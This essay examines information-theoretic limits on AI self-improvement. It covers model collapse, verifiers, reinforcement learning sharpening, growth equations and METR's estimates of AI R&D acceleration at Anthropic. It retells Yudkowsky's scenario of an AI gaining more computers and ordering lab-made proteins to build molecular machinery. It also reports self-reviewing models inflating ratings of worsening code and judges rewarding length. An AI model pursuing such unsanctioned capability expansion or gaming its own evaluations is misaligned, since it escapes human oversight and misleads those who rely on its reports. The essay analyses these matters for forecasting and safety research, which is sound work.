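The successor cannot change H(Q), the entropy of the first model's output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖R), is the extra loss, in bits, that results when the successor's probabilities differ from the first model's. It is never negative and is zero only when R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the first model.

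This holds even when the first model is wrong. Suppose it estimates a coin's chance of heads at 70%, when the true figure is 80%, and generates a long list of simulated tosses. On that list, an exact copy of the model has an average loss of 0.88 bits per toss. A successor that started with the true figure would have a loss of 0.92 bits, so training on the list would move its estimate towards 70%.

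Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim derive this result in the current version of a paper that first appeared as *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026). They conclude that pure self-imitation gives a model no direction in which to improve, and that any other objective that helps the successor should count as part of the loop. For example, the models in Huang and colleagues' experiment trained on the most probable of their own answers, a different target from Q.

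### What a finite sample leaves out

In practice a successor sees only a sample of what the first model could write. In the simplest case, each generation produces N examples, and the next generation adopts their frequencies exactly. One way to measure diversity is the chance that two random draws differ, V = 1 − Σ qᵢ², where qᵢ is the share of outcome i. On average,

V(next generation) = (1 − 1/N) × V(this generation).

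The factor comes from the chance, 1/N, that two random picks from the sample are the same example, in which case they can't differ. Otherwise they differ as often as two fresh draws would.

With N = 100 examples, each generation loses 1% of the remaining diversity on average, so about 37% is left after 100 generations. With a million examples, losing half would take about 693,000 generations.

Rare material disappears much sooner. If something makes up one in N of a model's output, it has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample of N items, however large N is. Once absent, it never comes back in this simple process.

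If N stays fixed, the process ends with one outcome repeated forever. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, note that each outcome's chance of being the one that survives equals its share at the start. A claim that appears in 90% of the starting texts therefore has a 90% chance of being the last one left, whether or not it is true.

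### Model collapse

Real language models don't simply copy frequencies, so Shumailov and colleagues also ran experiments. They used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. They then had the trained model continue passages from the articles, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset, used it to produce another, and so on.

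Performance got worse over the generations. The models produced more and more text that was typical of the first model, along with some that the first model would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. The team called the decline *model collapse*.

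Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the experiment under stricter conditions. Shumailov and colleagues had prompted their models with human text, whereas Le's models wrote from a blank start. After ten generations, perplexity had risen from 47 to 102. Mixing in fresh human text in every generation stopped the decline at a level that depended on how much there was:

| Fresh human text in each generation | Final perplexity | Rare words still in the training text |
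|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Le also tested a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations without fresh text, it had lost four-fifths of its rare words. Random resampling of words predicted the share of rare words left at every generation to within three percentage points, so sampling alone can explain the loss in this case.

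With OPT-125m, the same calculation predicted that only 33% of the rare words would survive, but 59% did. Le suggests this is probably because every generation started again from weights that Meta had trained on human writing. So even this loop was not fully closed, and a stricter one might have declined further.

A loop can also fall behind without forgetting anything, because the world changes. In a series of Le's experiments with 2,000 invented facts, the models gave more outdated answers the faster the facts changed. A formula in the paper shows why. Suppose the fresh data cover a random tenth of the facts in each generation, the model passes on everything else perfectly, and 5% of the facts change each time. The share of facts that the model has right settles at

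0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95),

or about 69%. With no fresh data at all, it would fall towards zero.

### Keeping the original data

These experiments discarded each generation's training data, apart from any fresh text they added. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so even the "real" data was machine-generated. A nine-million-parameter model started with a loss of 1.82. When new stories replaced the old ones, its loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. Keeping the old stories and adding the new ones gave a loss of 1.74 by the fourth generation, slightly better than at the start.

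Keeping the original stories made the difference, not the larger dataset. When the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large set of purely synthetic ones, the loss at the fourth generation was 2.18. The extra training that comes with more data may still explain why the result with the originals kept was better than the first model's.

They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's. If the data accumulate, it is

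1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first generation's, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By the hundredth generation the original data are only 1% of the total, but they still keep the error within this limit.

Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who included Schaeffer, disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and his 2025 co-authors think the most alarming predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their data after every generation, though they take the loss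 of rare material seriously.

Other researchers are less reassured. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from getting better at generalising. This and the finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues could both be correct, since a model's error can stay within a limit without continuing to fall.

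All these experiments reward a model only for matching the original data, so a model that went beyond its sources would get no credit for it. The experiments are good evidence that imitation alone makes models worse when the original data disappear, but they don't test a loop with a different aim.

### How much outside correction is enough?

In the first version of the paper, Zenil claimed to prove that collapse was inevitable for a self-improving AI. Let αₜ be the share of the training signal in generation t that comes from outside the model. Zenil argued that if αₜ shrinks to zero, the model must degenerate. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion involve systems that need less and less help, so αₜ would shrink to zero in those systems too.

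But a system that works without human help can still receive outside signals. Zenil's own definition of such signals includes feedback from the environment and answers that an external verifier has approved.

The current version gives up the claim that a vanishing share is enough to cause collapse. It uses a simple model in which each generation mixes a fixed outside distribution P with the previous generation's output:

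Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Each round leaves a fraction 1 − αₜ of the difference between the model and P. After t rounds, the fraction left is

(1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁).

As long as no single αₜ equals 1, this goes to zero exactly when the sum of all the αₜ is infinite. Suppose αₜ = 1/(t + 2), so the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum is infinite, and the fraction of the error left after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), or 1% after 99 rounds. If αₜ = 1/(t + 2)² instead, the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 0.64, and half of the original error remains forever. The outside share falls to zero in both cases, but only in the first does it fall slowly enough to correct the model completely.

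With finite samples, random errors can build up as well. Zenil and colleagues show that these errors die out if the *number* of outside examples per generation also grows without limit. For instance, generation t could have (t + 2)² examples, with t + 2 from outside. In generation 98, 100 of the 10,000 examples would then come from outside.

The current version also rejects the idea that every generation must lose some fixed amount of entropy, because it is too strong. A model that already repeats a single text has no diversity left to lose, and one that nearly does loses very little.

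In the first version, Zenil presented the Coding Theorem Method as escaping the limits on systems that only learn probabilities. The method estimates an object's Kolmogorov complexity by running many small programs and counting how many of them print it. In the current version, Zenil says that the method escapes neither the data processing inequality nor Levin's theorem. A preference for short programs may lead a system to a good explanation sooner, but it supplies no new observations of the world. Conservation of information applies to every method, so only practical tests can show whether this one is better.

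The revised paper is much more persuasive, but it is also a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion. The remaining objection is that anyone who predicts one must explain how the system will detect that it is improving. The mixing model can't explain this, because even perfect correction only brings a model to P. To go beyond P, a system needs a way to identify which of its outputs are better than the data it learned from.

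### What a verifier adds

A verifier can do this without providing any examples to imitate. The model makes many attempts, the verifier checks them, and the successor trains on those that pass. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, add the verifier's signal S to the data processing inequality. If X is what the model is trying to learn and Zₜ is the model after round t, then

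I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ).

The last term is the information that the signal adds about X beyond what the model already has. Without a signal, this term is zero and the bound reduces to the one for a closed loop. In this account, randomness produces a variety of attempts, and the signal is used to select among them.

Li and colleagues overstate their case when they say that synthetic data improve a model *only* when an outside signal adds information in this way. The models that Huang and colleagues tested improved by selecting their own most probable answers, with no outside signal. Proof checkers don't fit the claim well either. If the system already contains the checker's code, the verdicts add no Shannon information, though they can still make more information accessible. The claim fits experiments better, since their results add new information.

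A verifier has to stay independent of the model it checks. Li and colleagues describe a model that inferred a user's requirements from the conversation and judged whether answers met them. When they repeatedly trained it on its own verdicts, it became stricter each time and ended up rejecting nearly everything, although the answers had not changed.

Self-review can also become too lenient. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four programming models on their own code for five rounds. In some runs they kept all the code, in others only code that passed a fixed check, and in others only the quarter the model rated best. In the clearest case of self-review, the model's ratings of its code went up while the code got worse. They also prove that if a reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, its reviews have no effect on training.

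The fixed checks didn't prevent the decline either. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the shares of problems solved at the first attempt on two standard tests were:

| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| Five rounds, no filter | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Five rounds, code must compile | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Five rounds, model's own ratings | 12.2% | 7.1% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires outside verification. Their results support this less strongly than the paper suggests, since self-review did better than the compile check on one of these tests. But the compile check was a weak verifier. It only checks that code follows the programming language's rules, and such code can still give wrong answers. None of the main filters tested whether the code solved the problem.

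Verifiers that test the result itself have a much better record. Li and colleagues cite SATLUTION, in which language models rewrite programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. The system keeps versions that do well on benchmarks, and its best ones outperformed the human-designed winners of the field's annual competition without any change to the language models' parameters. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern when models revise their own answers. Self-correction can fail or even make answers worse without outside evidence, but it can improve them when errors are reliably detected.

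Even an independent verifier can reward the wrong features. Li and colleagues trained another judge on correct solutions from a model that wrote long answers and incorrect solutions from a model that wrote short ones. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training score kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving. After the researchers mixed the sources, accuracy began to rise again.

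### How many bits are in a verdict?

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. If the model passes once in 100 attempts, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average. At one pass in 1,000, it carries about 0.011 bits. A verdict on a problem that the model always or never solves carries no information. A system that learns from verdicts therefore needs problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it, and has to find harder ones as it improves.

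A million yes-or-no verdicts supply at most a million bits, about as much as 20,000 words of uncompressed text. That is far too little to teach a model all of medicine, but it can be plenty to show which of the model's existing approaches work, since identifying the best of 1,024 approaches takes only ten bits.

Li and colleagues argue that verdicts are more efficient than example answers for this purpose. If a problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, a model that learns to reproduce a particular one has to learn the ten bits that identify it, and those bits don't help with the next problem. A verdict is the same for every good solution, so it contains none of those bits. They think this is why training on verdicts often carries over to other subjects. In one case they cite, a judge trained only on right-or-wrong verdicts in mathematics also did well on code and logic.

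Their comparison leaves out an advantage of worked solutions. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a worked solution immediately gives it about ten bits of useful guidance, along with irrelevant details. The model would need hundreds of verdicts to get as much. Learning from verdicts is therefore slow when the model almost never succeeds, though it is efficient when the model already succeeds fairly often.

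### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

This bears on a dispute about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a standard way of training models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, a verifier marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Scores often rise substantially, but researchers disagree about whether the model gains new abilities or undergoes "sharpening", which means becoming more reliable at things it could already do.

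In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to test whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that they found reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 but fails to raise pass@k when k is large, and sometimes lowers it.

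Training can make a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt while removing its ability to solve some harder problems. Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and a harder one in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

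The 2026 paper on curricula explains why ordinary training tends to stay within the range of the original model. If the model never solves a problem in training, it has no successful attempt to learn from. With a one in 1,000 chance of success per attempt and 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is only 1.6%. The paper concludes that the model needs some outside structure before it can learn from such problems, and according to its title, a curriculum can provide it. If practice on easier problems raised the chance per attempt to one in 50, at least one of the 16 attempts would succeed 28% of the time, and the model could start learning from the harder ones.

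*ProRL* (2025) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues, claiming in its full title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues found may be partly due to how long developers had trained the models.

Pass@k is hard to interpret when k is large, however. A model with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt still has about a 5% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row, so a long run of failures doesn't prove that an ability is absent. The untrained model can also get a high pass@k by guessing rather than reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses blindly has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts.

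The difference between sharpening and new ability is also partly a matter of degree. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The model could already do every step, but it now usually solves a problem that it almost never solved before. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution of reinforcement learning as "a few decisions the base model would not make". In a long argument, a few such decisions can determine whether the model reaches a proof.

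For recursive self-improvement, how many attempts a model needs to succeed matters more than whether the untrained model could have succeeded eventually. If an AI needs 1,000 attempts to find one useful change to its own training code, and each attempt takes an hour to test, it will find about nine a year on one machine. If 60% of its attempts succeeded, it would find more than 5,000.

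## Do these theorems limit how fast AI can improve?

To turn these theorems into a speed limit, a critic has to add a fact about how quickly information arrives. Suppose a system's instruments deliver at most C bits a week about some question Y, and the system started with I₀ bits. By the chain rule, after t weeks its data carry at most

I₀ + C × t

bits about Y. If C never changes, knowledge of Y grows no faster than a straight line, however clever the system becomes. This is a more modest claim than that self-improvement is impossible, and it is harder to dismiss. It depends on whether a more capable system can raise C, and on how much it needs to know about Y in the first place.

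### Four ways to predict better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* models the growth of intelligence I as

dI/dt = O/R,

where O is the effort that goes into improving a system and R, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a smarter system puts in proportionally more effort and R stays the same, growth is exponential. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that R might also rise with intelligence. If O equals I, R stays at 1 and I starts at 1, this is the exponential case of Ord's equation, which reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. If R also equals I, intelligence reaches only 11.

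Benthall then asks how hard it is to improve prediction, since most intelligent behaviour depends on it. He considers a Bayesian reasoner, which gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

| What the reasoner could improve | Limit | Resistance to self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | A perfect update | Infinite at the limit |
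| Speed | The hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior probabilities | The true prior | Infinite |
| Data | None | Unknown |

Benthall concludes that a system can improve only a little by rewriting its own algorithms, and that it mainly needs faster hardware and better data. Both depend on its surroundings. If they become harder to obtain as the system advances, further improvement gets harder and growth slows. He admits that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion, but still thinks people worried about one should focus on policy on data access and storage.

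The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but they don't show how far a system is from reaching them. Perfect Bayesian updating is infeasible for most realistic problems, so a system may have much room to improve its approximations. Benthall calls the prior unalterable because anything learned from data is by definition not part of it. But a system can use what it learns from one problem as its prior for the next, as the treasure hunter did after noticing the palm trees. Data matter most to Benthall's conclusion, but he leaves their resistance to improvement unknown because it depends on an environment he doesn't model.

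Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also treats the question as quantitative, asking how much a system gains by investing its improved thinking in further improvement. In a "fizzle", returns might grow only with the logarithm of the work. A thousand units of work would then bring a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain would raise the total only to 6.915. In an explosion, each round of reinvestment brings enough to make the next round bigger.

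In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, an AI first rewrites its software and gets access to more computers, which requires no new factories. By the time these gains run out, it is clever enough to predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promise results within 72 hours, and uses the proteins they make to build molecular machinery. Better reasoning speeds up this AI's progress by letting it calculate things that others would have to measure and choose experiments that give quick results.

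One step of this scenario has largely happened. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over decades, then predicted more than 200 million others. It needed the original measurements, but not a new one for each prediction. There is much less evidence for the step from proteins to molecular factories, and Yudkowsky himself warns that such detailed scenarios add many assumptions.

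### A laboratory with one experiment a week

Suppose a laboratory is looking for a ten-step recipe for a new material. Each step has four options, and a week-long test of that step shows which option is right. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible recipes, so the laboratory needs 20 bits of information to identify the right one. Each test has four possible results and provides two bits, so the laboratory needs ten tests, which take ten weeks at one test a week.

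A better reasoner could shorten this. If old records already contain 12 of the 20 bits but nobody has extracted them, it could work them out and get the other eight in four weeks. It would still be under the information ceiling, but closer to it. If it could also design tests that settle two steps at once, each test would have 16 possible results and give four bits, and the work would take two weeks.

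Running a thousand tests at the same time helps more in some cases than in others. If the steps are independent, ten tests side by side settle the whole recipe in a week, and the other 990 add nothing. Suppose instead that a test of one step works only if all the earlier steps are right. The laboratory can then test the second step with each of the four possible first steps, the third with each of the 16 possible beginnings, and so on. Covering five steps takes

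1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341

tests, and covering a sixth would take another 1,024. With a thousand tests a week, the laboratory can therefore do five steps a week and finish in two weeks. It has a thousand times as many tests but works only five times as fast. Finishing in one week would take about 350,000 tests.

So C is not fixed, because a clever or wealthy laboratory can raise it by choosing better tests and running more of them. But a test with four possible results can't give more than two bits, and no laboratory that relies on these tests can finish in less than a week. To go faster, it would need a simulation or some early sign that predicts the result. Whether a good enough shortcut exists depends on the material and can't be determined from information theory.

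Some questions take much longer than a week to answer. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. The AI could look for changes in the blood that predict how people will age, but someone would eventually have to check those predictions.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

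The same article describes a dispute about how much real-world data a self-improving AI would need. Both sides accept that AI can generate useful training data in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can check the answers. They disagree about other fields, and about the parts of AI research that involve more than writing code.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, argues that data will slow an intelligence explosion because AI research requires skills that nobody has properly recorded. These include judging which ideas are promising, running computing clusters the size of small cities and manufacturing chips. An AI that learned more from each example would still lack examples of these skills. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed expects that collecting enough recordings would take months, that the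 first attempt to train on them would fail, and that delays like these would add several years.

Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI models, says a shortage of experts holds the work back. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Designing realistic attacks takes specialists, and there are few good ones to hire.

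Sceptics also describe a catch-22. A model can't generate realistic data about a messy environment until it understands that environment, and it won't understand the environment until it has such data. This is a practical version of the argument about closed loops, and it is correct about facts the model can't infer. But it doesn't show how much real data the model needs to get started.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks AI could need only a small amount of real-world data. He expects AI to discover far more efficient ways of learning, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. If an AI developed such a method mostly in digital environments, a small sample of real tasks might be enough to check that it also worked outside them.

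The comparison with teenagers is encouraging but incomplete, because a teenager starts driving lessons with an evolved brain and years of experience of roads, people and moving objects. The 20 hours only have to add what is missing. An AI would need an equivalent background, perhaps from the text and video it already has. The sceptics point out that self-driving cars took decades to develop, partly because safety limited how quickly each version could learn on real roads.

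Most of these delays come from persuading people to make recordings, finding out what is useful in them and waiting for the results of real decisions. Few come from a shortage of bits, since cameras on thousands of workers would record an enormous amount of information in a day. According to Transformer, the two sides disagree more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will. One side thinks this could begin within months of AI taking over its own research, and the other expects it to take five years, 20 years or longer.

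### From learning bounds to a growth equation

Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to combine limits on data, computing and energy in a single test for runaway growth. By runaway growth they mean that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If capability I grows at a rate of at least aIᵖ, with a greater than zero and p greater than 1, this happens no later than

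I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)).

If p is at most 1 and a stays bounded, it never happens. This is the growth equation from Ord's paper with different letters, but the framework also breaks p into parts. One part is the feedback from better algorithms. Another is β × u, where β measures how strongly progress responds to data and u is the percentage by which the data supply grows when capability rises by 1%. Computing power and energy have similar terms.

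For example, suppose that better algorithms contribute 0.6, β is 0.4, and computing and energy contribute nothing. There is no runaway growth if u is ½, which makes p 0.8, but there is if u is 2, which makes p 1.4. The result depends on whether a more capable AI can obtain data fast enough, which Benthall left open.

The framework applies learning theory to β. For some kinds of problem, statisticians have proved that the avoidable part of a learner's error can't fall faster than N^(−r), where N is the number of examples. For a learner that achieves this rate, halving this part of the error takes four times as many examples if r is ½, and 1,024 times as many if r is 0.1. Leaving aside a factor for other diminishing returns, the framework limits the effective value of β to β − r.

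The paper discusses the no-free-lunch theorems in one sentence, which says that r can be arbitrarily small when problems have no structure, and that this makes runaway growth less likely. The idea is sensible, because extra data help very little when r is small, but the formula gives the opposite result. If β is 0.4, lowering r from 0.3 to 0.01 raises the limit on β's effective value from 0.1 to 0.39, so the problems that are hardest to learn get the loosest limit. Even a corrected formula would need the value of r for the problems that AI systems actually face, which can't be derived from an average over all possible problems.

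The framework also makes strong assumptions. More resources must generally help, their effects must combine in a simple way, the exponents must settle near stable values as capability rises, and a single score must represent capability. The score that Anbar Jafari and colleagues propose compares a system's errors on a fixed set of tests with the lowest errors possible. Such a score reaches its maximum when every error is as low as possible, so it can't become infinite, however much AI improves.

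Ruling out infinite growth is not very reassuring either, because capability that doubled every month would satisfy the condition for no runaway growth and still rise 4,096-fold in a year. The framework's firmer limits come from engineering. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can do only so much computing per second, which restricts the pace until someone builds another data centre or finds a more efficient algorithm.

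### How long does each cycle take?

Equations like these model improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in cycles of designing a change, training or modifying a model, and testing it. Ord argues that the length of a cycle, which he calls the generation time, matters as much as the gain from each cycle.

Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor shows why, though he uses it for another purpose. In that reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. The reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same growth per generation.

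Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many cycles fit into that time and the gains add up without limit. Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 in which both would happen. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then work twice as fast on the new ones. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

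2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

If an improvement cycle can't get shorter than some minimum, capability never becomes infinite, however large the gains. When each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, growth eventually becomes exponential, which can still be very fast. If capability doubles in each cycle, two years of six-month cycles multiply it by 16, and two years of one-month cycles multiply it by nearly 17 million.

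Ord thinks there is probably a minimum. Replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest cycles affect only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out if nothing else improved. He also says a lack of training data might stop an intelligence explosion, because some skills may be impossible to learn from the data available.

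In the laboratory example, information theory limits how much can be learned from each test, but not how long the test takes. That depends on chemistry, biology or the time it takes to build a factory. Faster thinking shortens only the time spent thinking.

### Harder ideas and slow steps

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that an intelligence explosion may be physically possible, but argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such rapid growth to last. His argument doesn't rely on any of the information theorems.

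One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad attributes these declines to the problems rather than the researchers, so he expects AI researchers to face them too.

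Thorstad is probably right that research productivity falls, but this stops progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to make up for it. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would supply more research effort than the last. Thorstad's examples come from periods when the number of researchers couldn't grow in this way. The exponent in the growth equation measures the balance between falling productivity and growing effort.

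Thorstad also argues that a single slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. But Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, which he thinks would be dangerous even if growth never accelerated again.

A reply to critics of the hypothesis, co-written by Davidson, makes a similar distinction. It argues that a weak version is much easier to defend than the strong one and would be nearly as worrying for safety. It also uses a mathematical model to show when strong growth could occur.

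Any such model depends on how much research a thousand copies of an AI can do, which is difficult to estimate. Proponents often assume that twice as many copies do about twice as much research, because they can work on different problems. Critics answer that copies share the same blind spots. Copies that have all learned from the same data have no more information about the world than one copy does. But they can make more of that information accessible by computing in parallel, and they can collect new information by running different experiments.

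How fast AI appears to improve also depends on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad says that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Ord responds to such claims by noting that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. It isn't clear which scale comes closer to measuring intelligence.

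### Twice the pace on tasks with clear answers

Measurements of AI research have begun to replace some of these assumptions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

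The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central figure of 1.9 for the speed-up, based on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The central figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

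Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Labour has grown much faster than before while computing power has not, yet progress has roughly doubled in speed. He thinks this rules out the view that extra labour makes little difference unless computing power grows equally fast. A shortage of computing power could slow progress later, and he says an intelligence explosion "still could go either way".

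METR also measures models' time horizons. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In METR's original plot, time horizons doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But Ord warns that a time horizon could become infinite just because a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

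Progress looks less impressive where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results may soon be out of date.

Even a long record of rapid progress might not show whether growth will keep accelerating. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can't settle this without strong assumptions about what happens beyond that range. Thorstad makes the same objection to Chalmers, who supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. A single comparison from the early days of computing can't show that returns will stay high through many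 cycles of self-improvement.

The acceleration is good evidence that AI can speed up its own development. But we can learn little from it about limits in fields where results come slowly, because a program usually passes or fails its tests within minutes. Even someone who expects slow experiments to hold back medicine would predict rapid progress in programming.

Suppose each round of a drug project takes one month to design a molecule and eleven months to test it. An AI that designs molecules a hundred times faster shortens each round from twelve months to just over eleven, however high it scores on a design benchmark. If its designs are also good enough that the project succeeds in three rounds instead of ten, the project finishes more than six years sooner. To find out which case is more realistic, researchers would have to record how many rounds real projects need and how long each takes.
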